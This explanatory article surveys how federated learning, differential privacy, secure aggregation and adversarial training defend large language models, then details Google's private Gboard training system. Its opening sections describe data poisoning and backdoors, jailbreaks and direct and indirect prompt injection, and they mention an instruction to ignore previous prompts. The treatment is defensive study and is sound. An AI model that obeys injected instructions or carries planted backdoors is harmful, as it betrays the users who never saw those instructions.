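# Federated learning and adversarial robustness as defences for large language models

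## Federated learning, adversarial training and the attacks they are meant to stop

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that many parties hold, without giving the training coordinator readable access to that data. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. The best-known way to improve it is adversarial training, in which developers search for attacks that work against the model and then train the model on them. Researchers developed both methods on smaller systems, federated learning largely on models for mobile phones and adversarial training on image classifiers, and later applied them to large language models.

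A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller one to fit it to a task or teach it which requests to refuse. People use it through a chat window or inside an application that also feeds it documents, web pages and e-mails. When the application lets the model take actions, such as sending a message or running a program, engineers call the whole system an agent.

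### Where each attack occurs

The possible attackers change over the course of a large language model's development and use. In *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) identify them at five stages: pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval of outside documents, deployment, and deployment as an agent. During pre-training, the attacker may be a data contributor or the developer. During fine-tuning, it may be an outside firm hired to do the work. After release it is mostly the user, but when models are deployed as agents it may also be another agent. A defence against one of these attackers may not stop the others.

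In poisoning, the earliest of these attacks, the attacker plants text in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A web-sized corpus is too large for anyone to read through and find the planted text. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays hidden because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as one odd word, appears in the input. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the number needed hardly changed as the training set grew. It also cites a medical study in which false statements amounting to 0.001% of the training tokens raised the likelihood of harmful answers by 7 to 11% without changing scores on the usual clean benchmarks.

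Gradient inversion is an attack on the training process in which someone with access to a gradient tries to reconstruct the text it was computed from. A gradient contains one number for each of the model's weights, showing how far and in which direction to change that weight to reduce the model's error on a piece of text. The attack is possible because these numbers depend on the text and so contain information about it. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) calls this gradient leakage and notes that it requires inside access, which an ordinary customer of a commercial model does not have. The coordinator of a classical federated system has this access by design, since clients send it their gradients or the weight changes computed from them.

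A finished model can leak training data through its outputs. Language models memorise some of their training text, and extraction attacks recover it. Wang and colleagues recall an early demonstration in which suitable opening words made GPT-2 produce people's e-mail addresses and telephone numbers. In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. That alone can be damaging if, for example, the training set consisted of one clinic's patients. The simplest version measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" when the error falls below a threshold, because models usually predict text they were trained on more accurately than other text. Das and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, which trains several imitation models on known data, then trains a classifier on how their outputs differ between members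 and non-members.

The remaining attacks need only text. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Das and colleagues report two explanations from the literature for why jailbreaks work. The first is that safety training competes with other things the model has learned, such as following instructions, and a prompt can exploit that conflict. The second is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pre-training, so the model may be able to answer a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

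Prompt injection makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its intended ones. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions to divert an application from its task or make it reveal its hidden instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker places them in material that the model reads for someone else. Chen and colleagues cite a demonstration against Bing Chat and code-completion tools that used instructions in web pages and code comments. The literature does not clearly separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, and Das and colleagues describe injection as a way around safety filters. The difference matters for defence because a model would not ordinarily refuse an injected instruction to forward an e-mail, for example. The victim in that case is the user, who never saw the instruction.

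### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the classical algorithm of federated learning. The coordinator, called the server, sends the current global model to a number of clients. Each client trains that copy on its own data for a few steps and sends back the new weights, or the change in them, which is called the update. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the next global model. A client with more data counts for more:

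$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{(k)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, $n$ is the total across all $K$ clients, and $w_{t+1}^{(k)}$ is the weights after client $k$'s local training.

Take a model with a single weight, now at 0.40, and two clients. Anna's phone holds 300 sentences and Ben's holds 100. Local training moves Anna's copy to 0.60 and Ben's to 0.20. The new global weight is

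$$\tfrac{300}{400}\times 0.60+\tfrac{100}{400}\times 0.20=0.45+0.05=0.50.$$

Anna's update was +0.20 and Ben's was −0.20, so their sentences pulled the weight in opposite directions, and the larger set determined the direction of the combined update. Such differences between clients' data slow federated training, and much of the technical literature deals with them. The basic method protects privacy only by sending the server these two numbers instead of the sentences. With billions of weights instead of one, however, the updates can reveal a good deal about the sentences.

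Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Large Language Models*, distinguish two settings that use this algorithm but differ in most other ways. In a cross-device federation, the clients are many small devices, usually phones, as with Google's phone keyboard. They have limited memory and battery power, may drop out mid-round, and each hold the data of roughly one person. A cross-silo federation joins a few organisations, such as hospitals, banks or laboratories. Their machines are powerful and stay connected, but each organisation holds many people's records, and law or contract may forbid it to share them.

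Anyone who can install an app may be able to join a federation of phones as a client and send it a poisoned update. Organisations can vet one another and sign contracts, but a single dishonest or hacked member of a federation of three still contributes about a third of the result. "Private" also means something different in each setting. A federation of phones has to hide individual users, while a hospital has to hide each of its patients but seldom needs to hide that it took part.

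Size is an obstacle in either setting. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each makes an update of 14 gigabytes, for every client in every round. According to Wang and colleagues this is why researchers use federated learning mostly to fine-tune existing language models, and seldom to pre-train them. Fine-tuning allows a shortcut called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin added matrices whose product is the weight change:

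$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many, and clients train and send only $B$ and $A$.

Averaging LoRA's two matrices separately introduces an error, because the average of two products is generally not the product of the averages. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, if one client arrives at $B=1$ and $A=2$ and the other at $B=3$ and $A=0$, their weight changes are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1. A server that averages $B$ and $A$ separately gets 2 and 1, which gives a weight change of 2. One remedy in the survey by Yao and colleagues, a variant called FFA-LoRA, gives all clients the same fixed $A$ and trains only $B$, so both ways of averaging give the same result. Other variants let strong and weak devices use matrices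 of different rank. LoRA reduces traffic and computing but does not in itself protect privacy, since the small matrices are still computed from the client's text.

### Limiting what updates and models reveal

Two further techniques are meant to close the gaps that federated averaging leaves, and they close different ones.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the outcome of a computation. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every $S$,

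$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value gives a stronger guarantee. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ a person's presence can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11, at $\varepsilon=1$ by about 2.7, and at $\varepsilon=10$ by about 22,000. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which that bound fails, and designers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people. The inequality holds against every attacker, including those using methods not yet invented. It is an upper limit, so a large $\varepsilon$ means that the guarantee is weak, but the model may still leak little or nothing.

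In federated training the mechanism has two steps. The first is clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a fixed bound $C$ down to that length:

$$\bar u_k=u_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert u_k\rVert}\right)$$

With a clipping limit of $C=1$, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). Random noise is then added to the sum of the clipped updates before the server divides by the number of clients. The noise is drawn from a bell curve whose width is proportional to $C$. Clipping limits how much any one client can contribute, and the noise is wide enough to hide a contribution of that size. Systems of this type usually count all clients equally, because weighting them by how much data they have would let a client with a lot of data exceed the limit.

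The noise added to the sum does not depend on the number of clients. Averaging over 10,000 phones makes it almost negligible, but averaging over three hospitals can leave enough noise to obscure the signal. Federations of organisations therefore more often use DP-SGD, in which each organisation clips the contribution of each of its records and adds noise.

Noise of this kind lowers the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite results in which it often pushed accuracy on sentiment tasks such as SST-2 to around 50% at privacy budgets ($\varepsilon$) below 3. SST-2 asks whether a line from a film review is positive or negative, so 50% is about what random guessing would achieve. These results come from particular models and settings, and the loss may differ elsewhere. They also find no widely accepted method for choosing $\varepsilon$, so a developer could pick the value at which the model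 still works and call the result private.

The limit's protection also depends on the unit it is defined for. If that unit is one person, the limit protects a sentence that only one person typed. A confidential memo on the phones of 200 employees gets far weaker protection, or none, because removing one employee's data leaves 199 copies.

Secure aggregation deals with the server. It is a cryptographic protocol through which the server learns the sum of the clients' updates and no single one of them. Return to Anna and Ben. Each client first multiplies its update by its share of the data, which gives Anna 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 and Ben 0.25 × (−0.20) = −0.05. Their phones agree on a secret random number, say 7.31. Anna's phone adds it and Ben's subtracts it:

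$$\text{Anna sends } 0.15+7.31=7.46,\qquad \text{Ben sends } -0.05-7.31=-7.36.$$

The server can learn nothing useful from either message alone. When it adds them, the masks cancel and leave 0.10, and 0.40 + 0.10 gives the same new weight of 0.50 as before. Protocols used in practice do this for every pair of clients. They use whole numbers that wrap round at a maximum, so that a masked value looks perfectly random. They also distribute pieces of the secrets so that the server can still complete the sum if a phone loses its connection.

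With only two clients, each can work out the other's contribution. Anna sees the global weight move by 0.10, knows that she contributed 0.15, and can subtract to find that the other client contributed −0.05. The protection grows with the number of honest clients in the sum, but even a large sum may reveal a rare phrase unless somebody has added noise to it. A server that cannot see individual updates also cannot inspect them for poison.

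### Adversarial training and the permitted input

Adversarial training is a contest between two optimisations, one inside the other. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, with the symbols slightly simplified,

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D}\left[\max_{\Delta\in P} L_{\theta}(x+\Delta,\,y)\right].$$

$L_\theta(x,y)$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model with weights $\theta$ is on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. The inner part searches the permitted changes $P$ for the change $\Delta$ that makes the loss largest. The outer part adjusts the weights to make this worst loss small on average over the data. In practice, the program holds the weights fixed, nudges the input several times in the direction that raises the loss, moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted set, and then trains the model on the altered input with the correct answer. With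 ten nudges, each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

Much depends on $P$, which is easy to define for images. Every pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, and each can be allowed to change by at most, say, 8. A person would still recognise a photograph of a cat after such changes, so the right answer stays the same, and the permitted inputs form a simple region that a computer can search in small steps.

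Text has no such region, because a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Adding two letters to "safe" makes it "unsafe" and reverses the meaning of a sentence about a drug, while "this medicine has never hurt anyone" means much the same as "the drug is safe" but shares almost no words with it. A limit on the number of changed letters or words therefore allows some edits that change the correct answer and excludes others that preserve it. The program also cannot try every combination, since twenty free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $10^{94}$ of them.

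The idea of a small change breaks down with prompt injection, because an attacker who controls a web page can add a word or ten paragraphs. Whether an instruction is an attack also depends on where it came from. "Delete the draft" is a legitimate order from the user but an attack when it appears in an incoming e-mail. Das and colleagues use the older definition of an adversarial input, $x'=x+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small amount of noise, but they illustrate it with a user who tells the model to ignore its previous prompt, which is a whole new instruction.

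Developers can get around this difficulty in two ways. They can perturb the lists of numbers by which the model represents tokens internally, where small changes are possible, but the result may not correspond to any text a person could type. Or they can train on attacks that people or programs have found, which are real text but include only what the search found. In both cases, $P$ only approximates what an attacker may do, so a low attack success rate measured on $P$ is weak evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who has studied it. Tests of prompt defences against such adaptive attackers have confirmed this.

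### Which defence reaches which attack

In the table, "no" means that the technique does nothing against the attack by its own mechanism, whatever else it may be good for.

| Attack | Federated learning alone | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator reads the raw data | Yes: clients keep it | Not needed for this | No | No |
| Gradient inversion | No: sending updates creates the opening | Yes, against a server that would read single updates | Yes, if the noise goes in before the attacker sees the update | No |
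| Extraction of memorised text | No | No | Limits it for text that few people hold | No |
| Membership inference | No | No | Yes, to the degree that ε is small | No |
| Poisoning and backdoors | No: every client can contribute poison | No: it hides the poisoned update | Partly: clipping caps each client's push | Partly, for kinds of poison foreseen in training |
| Jailbreak | No | No | No | Partly, for attacks like those in training |
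| Direct prompt injection | No | No | No | Partly, for attacks like those in training |
| Indirect prompt injection | No | No | No | Partly, for attacks like those in training |

Federated learning alone gets one "yes" in the table, because it controls who sees the data. A model can memorise its training text just as well when the text stays on a phone, and anyone who can query the finished model can try to extract that text. Once the model is in use, a malicious web page affects it in the same way whether it was trained in one data centre or on a million devices. Federated learning and adversarial training barely overlap in the table except on poisoning, where federation makes the problem harder. They can therefore be combined without conflict, but differential privacy is still needed to address extraction and membership inference.

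### What the surveys propose

Surveys of language-model security are reserved about federated learning and adversarial training, though the two are often paired. Das and colleagues never propose federated learning as a defence. They discuss it as the setting in which gradients leak, and note that training large models this way takes very high computing power. They list random noise, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted numbers) as defences against gradient leakage. They name adversarial training as a remedy once, in a table, against a method for extracting telephone numbers. A passage on gradient leakage also recommends something close to it, optimising the model so that adversarial changes have little effect. For jailbreaks and injections, they mostly suggest filters, reminders to the model, and rewording or scrambling the prompt. They add that most existing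 defences had been tried only on smaller language models.

Wang and colleagues compared their own survey with eleven others and credited only two of them with covering federated learning. They write that federated learning "offers an effective solution" specifically to language models' dependence on huge text collections and computing resources. In the same discussion, they warn that shared gradients may let malicious participants reconstruct private text or infer facts about other participants. In a different chapter, they suggest adversarial training to protect agents against jailbreaks, but they cite no test on agents. They report elsewhere that adversarial training can make a model forget what it had learned before.

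The most favourable account of federated learning comes from a survey of the subject by Yao and colleagues. They argue that hospitals, banks and law firms cannot safely pool sensitive records, and that exchanging only updates reduces the privacy risk. Some risk remains, since they also report attacks that recover private text from federated language models with high fidelity.

Chen and colleagues, whose literature search ran to May 2026, compare seven types of defence: data cleaning, adversarial training, output filters, training on human feedback, data augmentation, controls on retrieved documents, and controls on agents. They do not include federated learning, partly because they exclude gradient leakage from their scope. They list adversarial training as a defence against prompt injection and repeat an earlier paper's judgement that it is the only empirically strong defence against attacks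 on a model in use. The evidence they tabulate for it is weaker than that judgement suggests, since four of the five studies used image collections such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where the change an attacker may make is easy to define.

They rate adversarial training as high in cost and unable to scale, and recommend it only for controlled fine-tuning. They also rate it as having little relevance to retrieval systems and agents, which are the systems that indirect prompt injection targets. For high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance, they recommend layering data cleaning, output filters and training on human feedback, with separate controls on any documents and tools the model can reach.

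## Federated learning with provable privacy in Google's phone keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, contains small language models that suggest the next word, complete phrases and correct typing errors. Google trains these models on what people type, for which web text is a poor substitute. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) cites work in which training on users' own text was still necessary for good results, even with web-scale data and models with billions of parameters. Users' text can contain sensitive information such as addresses, telephone numbers and social security numbers (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*).

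Google has combined federated learning with differential privacy. For years, the phones computed the model updates and a Google server added the noise. In September 2026, Google researchers published a different design, in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it.

### Training on the phones

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the older system. Its models had between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights, depending on vocabulary size. A phone could take part only while charging, idle and on an unmetered network. In each round, at least 6,500 phones sent clipped updates, and the server added noise to their sum. Training took between 430 and 3,600 rounds. Google first pre-trained the models on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on private text and so used less of the privacy budget.

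Much of the privacy in this design depended on the server working as promised. The server added the noise after receiving the updates, and phone owners could not check that it did. Secure aggregation would have hidden the individual updates, but only two of the more than twenty models that Xu and colleagues report used it, and it made training noticeably slower. For the other models, Google relied on access controls, code review and an isolated aggregation service, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023).

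Secure aggregation also fails if the server's operator is dishonest. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sybil attack, in which the operator invents thousands of phones that all send zeros and puts one real phone among them. The protocol hides each update but reveals the sum, which is the real phone's update. Phones can add noise before sending their updates, and Google used this approach for an Android text-selection feature. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the amount of noise was too small to support a meaningful formal guarantee.

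### Noise that partly cancels

The standard method, DP-SGD, gives its best guarantees when the operator picks each round's participants uniformly at random. Google could not do that, because phones become available when their owners plug them in. It instead used DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which compensates for the lack of random selection by using noise that is correlated across rounds.

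The model after many rounds depends on the running total of all the updates so far. If the server adds independent noise in every round, the noise in that total keeps growing. DP-FTRL subtracts part of the earlier noise again in later rounds. In a very simple version, the server makes a fresh random draw $z_t$ in round $t$ but adds

$$z_t-\tfrac12 z_{t-1}.$$

If the first draw is 8, the server adds 8 in round one and subtracts 4 in round two, leaving 4 of it in the running total.

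This has a price, because an observer who sees every intermediate model can work backwards through the subtraction. What the observer then has is the fresh draws added to a smeared version of the updates, in which an update from round one shows up at full strength in round one, at half strength in round two, at a quarter in round three, and so on. The noise has to hide the whole trail. For an update of length 1 the trail has the length

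$$\sqrt{1^2+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2+\dots}=\sqrt{\tfrac43}\approx 1.15,$$

so each draw must be about 15% larger than before. Since half of each draw later disappears from the total, the noise that remains after many rounds is still only about 58% of what independent draws would leave.

The same arithmetic explains why it helps to space out a phone's participations. Suppose one phone contributes twice, with the same update each time. If the two rounds are far apart, it leaves two separate trails. If they are consecutive, the trails overlap and add up to 1, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on:

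$$\text{far apart: }\sqrt{\tfrac43+\tfrac43}\approx 1.63,\qquad \text{consecutive: }\sqrt{1^2+1.5^2+0.75^2+\dots}=2.$$

Hiding the overlapping trails takes about 22% more noise for the same guarantee. In Gboard, the cancellation stretches over many more rounds than in this example, so a phone must wait much longer between appearances. This also limits how often it can take part. With at least 1,000 rounds between appearances, a phone can take part at most five times in a run of 5,000 rounds.

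The 2026 system uses a more elaborate version of this mechanism, which McMahan and colleagues call a buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism. It keeps a few running records of past noise, lets each fade at its own rate, and subtracts a weighted mix of them. An alternative mechanism adds slightly less noise but needs far more memory, and its performance drops quickly if what engineers assume before training about the number of rounds or the spacing turns out to be wrong.

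Google states the resulting guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which suits bell-curve noise. Its budget is a number $\rho$. A training procedure $M$ satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in the data of one device, and for every $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha\big(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')\big)\le \rho\,\alpha,\qquad D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

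$D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the rare outcomes that would identify a person. If one device's data can shift the output by a distance of at most $\Delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\rho=\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. In the example above, if the two participations are in consecutive rounds instead of far apart and the noise stays the same, $\rho$ rises by 50%.

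The older system used a timer on each phone to space out its participation in training. When Google raised the timer for its Spanish next-word model from 24 hours to 144, the smallest gap between a phone's appearances grew from 313 rounds to 526, and $\rho$ fell from 0.81 to 0.35. But the privacy guarantee depends on the gap in rounds, and the number of rounds in 144 hours depends on how many phones are available, so the engineers learned the actual gap only after training.

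### From the phone to the trained model

The new system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), removes this uncertainty by collecting all the data before training begins. It builds on the design that Eichner and colleagues proposed in 2024, which Google had already used for statistics. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Google Research) describes using it to find new words that people type, and *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes using it to study how people use generative AI features on their phones.

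The central component is the trusted execution environment, hardware that runs code in isolation from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs. Google uses AMD and Intel server processors with this feature. When software starts in the isolated area, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if the code changes, and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation. The chain of trust from phone to model has six steps.

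1. Engineers write the training program in Python. They place its full text in an access policy, together with the fingerprints of the software that may run it, and publish the policy in a public log.
2. A key management service, which itself runs in trusted execution environments, offers phones a public key for encrypting data and keeps the matching private key. Before using the public key, the phone checks that both the service's software and the access policy appear in the log.
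3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it cryptographically to that policy and uploads it. Google stores the data but cannot read it.
4. When Google starts a training run, the key service examines the attestation of the machine that asks for the data. It releases the private key only if the fingerprints match the policy.
5. This first machine, the root, shares out the work to other machines. It checks their attestations as well and talks to them over encrypted channels.
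6. The program decrypts the data inside the isolated area, computes and clips each device's contribution, adds noise and releases only the noisy model.

The key service must also stop Google from releasing the result of the same round twice with fresh noise, because Google could average the two results and remove part of the noise. Google could use a crash as a pretext, since long training runs do need to restart. The service therefore records the last released result. Daly and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that saves its state every round, releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It may resume from the encrypted states saved in rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because resuming earlier would release the model of round 200 a second time.

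Adding fake phones to a round no longer helps a dishonest operator either. The noise is large enough to hide one device even if every other device in the round is fake, and the phone can verify in advance that only the logged program can read its data.

The chain proves which program handled the data, but a person has to read that program to find out whether it adds enough noise. Eichner and colleagues accept that a careless or malicious policy author could publish a program that protects nobody, and they promise only that outsiders could detect it. Google may also keep some inputs out of the log, including settings and proprietary code that processes each user's data separately. This need not weaken the guarantee, because clipping limits each device's contribution whatever the secret code computes, but an auditor has to confirm that the program clips the results and adds noise after that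 code runs.

### Coverage, spacing and the A/B test

The figures in the table come from Google's own comparison of the two systems, on three different occasions with different models.

| Model and measure | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 3,000 rounds: devices that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| English, 5,000 rounds: most participations by one device | 8 | 3 |
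| English, 5,000 rounds: smallest gap between participations | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| English, 5,000 rounds: noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English, live test: privacy budget ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English, live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Over the 38 days of the older Japanese run, 35.5 million phones were available at some point. Of these, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it, usually because somebody unplugged the phone or it lost its connection. The server tended to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, so the model learned disproportionately from their owners. In the new system, a phone only has to prepare and send its data once. Collecting 17.8 million uploads took about six days, and training then used all of them evenly.

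For the English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round, enough for about 1,800 rounds before any device had to appear again. So no device appeared more than three times in 5,000 rounds. A fourth appearance would have become necessary shortly before round 5,500. The noise requirement jumps whenever another appearance becomes necessary, so Daly and colleagues advise stopping training just before that happens.

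Google could use the advantage to add less noise, to give a stronger guarantee, or both, and for the live test it chose a stronger guarantee. It gave keyboards with different models to groups of 3.5 million devices each and compared the best model from the new system with the English model then in production. People typed about as fast with either and corrected about as many of Gboard's words. The privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215. The first figure is what the production model would have had with the newer noise mechanism, so the gain in the table comes from collecting data in advance, not from better mathematics. Google tried only one training configuration per model, so further gains may be possible.

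A threefold smaller $\rho$ is not a threefold smaller $\varepsilon$. A standard formula converts one into the other:

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $\delta=10^{-10}$, the value Google uses for its Gboard models, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 23.03, and

$$\rho=0.215:\ \varepsilon\approx 0.215+4.45\approx 4.7,\qquad \rho=0.641:\ \varepsilon\approx 0.641+7.68\approx 8.3.$$

Because of the square root, $\varepsilon$ shrinks by a factor of about 1.8. The formula slightly overestimates $\varepsilon$. For $\rho=0.89$ it gives 9.9, while the more exact accounting of Xu and colleagues gives 9.01, so the true values for the two English models are probably somewhat lower as well. The improvement in terms of probabilities is larger than either ratio suggests. At $\varepsilon=8.3$ one device's data can multiply the probability of a result by up to about 4,000, and at 4.7 by up to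 about 110. The new bound still allows a lot of leakage in theory, and Daly and colleagues did not try to extract text from the model to measure how much it leaks in practice.

Privacy budgets are comparable only if they cover the same unit of data. Both of these budgets cover everything a single device contributed. Sun and colleagues report a much smaller $\varepsilon$ of 0.315 for an earlier Gboard project that searched for new words, but that figure covers only one contributed word, and each user could contribute up to 60.

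### Whether this is still federated learning

The new Gboard system is not federated learning by the definition that most of the field learned. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) requires that each client's raw data stay with that client and that clients send only focused updates for immediate aggregation. In the new system, the data leaves the phone and may wait on a server for days.

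In 2024 Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition that leaves out the location of the data. They wrote that a complete federated system should let clients keep full control over their data, the programs allowed to use it and how those programs anonymise it. They argued that the old rule described only a means of achieving privacy. Their argument has force because the older system kept the text on the phone but still sent the server updates from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct it. It also gave phone owners no way to verify the noise. The new system protects them better on both counts, as long as the hardware works.

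If the hardware fails, however, the old rule seems wiser. A breach of the new system could expose text directly, whereas an attacker who breached the older server would have obtained updates and still had to turn them back into text. The 2019 rule was also easier to check, at least in principle, because it concerned where data went, while the 2024 definition depends on terms such as "full control" and "appropriate transparency". Google wrote the new definition shortly before building a system that fits it, and its engineers had raised the idea of sending raw data to a trusted execution environment as early as 2023, in the white paper by Zhang and colleagues.

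The new system meets the control part of the definition least well. Phone owners can still opt out of training, but the 2024 paper set a higher goal. People should be able to choose among individual training tasks, or let an organisation they trust choose for them, and to withdraw access to their data at once or after a short time. In the 2026 system, uploaded data has an expiry date, after which the key service should refuse to release the key. Daly and colleagues describe this enforcement as best-effort, so expiry does not provide the same kind of guarantee as the noise.

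Whether the new system is called federated may matter less than it seems. If the essential feature of federated learning is that the coordinator can never read the raw data, the new system qualifies, but its protection comes from the design of a processor rather than from keeping the data on users' phones. Daly and colleagues concede that calling a system federated has never been enough to describe its privacy.

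### Relying on the chip maker

Eichner and colleagues claim that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as its manufacturer promises or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. An outside criminal therefore faces two barriers, because a flaw in the chip is of little use without access to Google's machines. But the guarantee is also supposed to hold against Google, which already has that access, so anyone who does not trust Google has to trust AMD or Intel.

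The designers put three kinds of attack on the hardware out of scope. First, someone with physical access to the machine could tap the connections between processor and memory. Eichner and colleagues note that this takes great skill but that they know of no remedy. Second, someone who runs the machine could watch it from outside through side channels, such as its timing, its pattern of memory access or the size of its messages. If a program takes longer over longer texts, for instance, its running time reveals something about the length of a text that nobody can read. Third, an attacker could exploit an ordinary flaw in the processor or in the software it hosts. Eichner and colleagues say that their first version is not fully robust against a malicious data centre operator who can exploit such a flaw.

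These admissions mean that "provable" describes only part of the system. The mathematics of the noise is proven, and the program's identity can be verified, but the program's isolation from the operator depends on the engineering of commercial hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of this hardware has known limitations.

One option would be to combine hardware with cryptography, so that an attacker has to defeat both. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) describes a Google system that combines a new secure aggregation protocol with trusted execution environments. The system computes statistics and does not train models. Extending it to training would be harder, because secure aggregation only adds numbers, while the Gboard program has to read the text to compute gradients.

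A smaller weakness is that the operator can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, although not what they contain. The known remedy is to hide this by shuffling the data or by fetching more than the program needs. The same amount of noise would then give a stronger guarantee, because an attacker could no longer tell in which rounds a given device took part.

### The cost of a larger model

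So far Google has used the new system for models of up to 10 million weights, which the older system could also handle. In 2024 Daly and colleagues put the older system's practical limit, set by phone networks and hardware, at 10 to 20 million. The bottlenecks are now the isolated servers, which do not yet use graphics processors, and the traffic between the root machine and its workers, rather than the phones. The reported runs needed as few as 14 machines. Engineers can probably remove these obstacles with time and money, but the noise imposes a different kind of limit.

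DP-SGD and its relatives add noise to every weight, so a model with more weights receives more noise in total. The clipping limit, meanwhile, keeps the useful signal from growing. If $M$ is the number of weights, $B$ the number of examples in a batch and $\sigma$ the noise multiplier, then the noise in the averaged update has a length of about

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{M}}{B}$$

times the clipping limit. For a billion weights and a noise multiplier of 0.61, a batch of 6,500 gives noise three times as long as the longest possible update. A batch of 518,000 brings it down to about 4%. Large private models therefore need enormous batches, and those require a great many people's data and a great deal of computing.

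In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how these quantities trade off. They trained BERT-family models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 to 778 million weights and 18 levels of noise. They used the results to estimate the best use of any given amount of computing, data and privacy budget. For the same amount of computing, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. At $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

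McKenna and colleagues also found that adding computing power eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and a privacy budget of $\varepsilon=1$, the model hardly improves beyond about $10^{20}$ operations, when it has 114 million weights. Ordinary language models show no such ceiling even at extreme scales. Raising the ceiling requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. They estimate that a developer could optimally train a model with a billion weights using data from a billion people, an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 and some $10^{23}$ operations. The Gboard experiments collected 11.8 and 17.8 million uploads. The estimates apply to training from scratch on a different task, so they do not give an exact limit for a keyboard, but they suggest that this much data would support a model well below a billion weights.

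Google nevertheless trained a private model of that size. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a text-generating model with a billion weights, trained under differential privacy from the first step. At its release, it was the largest such model with openly available weights. Training used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and ran for 100,000 steps, with batches of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. That makes about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or roughly 53,000 per weight, compared with the 20 per weight usually recommended for making the best use of computing in ordinary training. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight and token, the run took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, close to McKenna and colleagues' figure.

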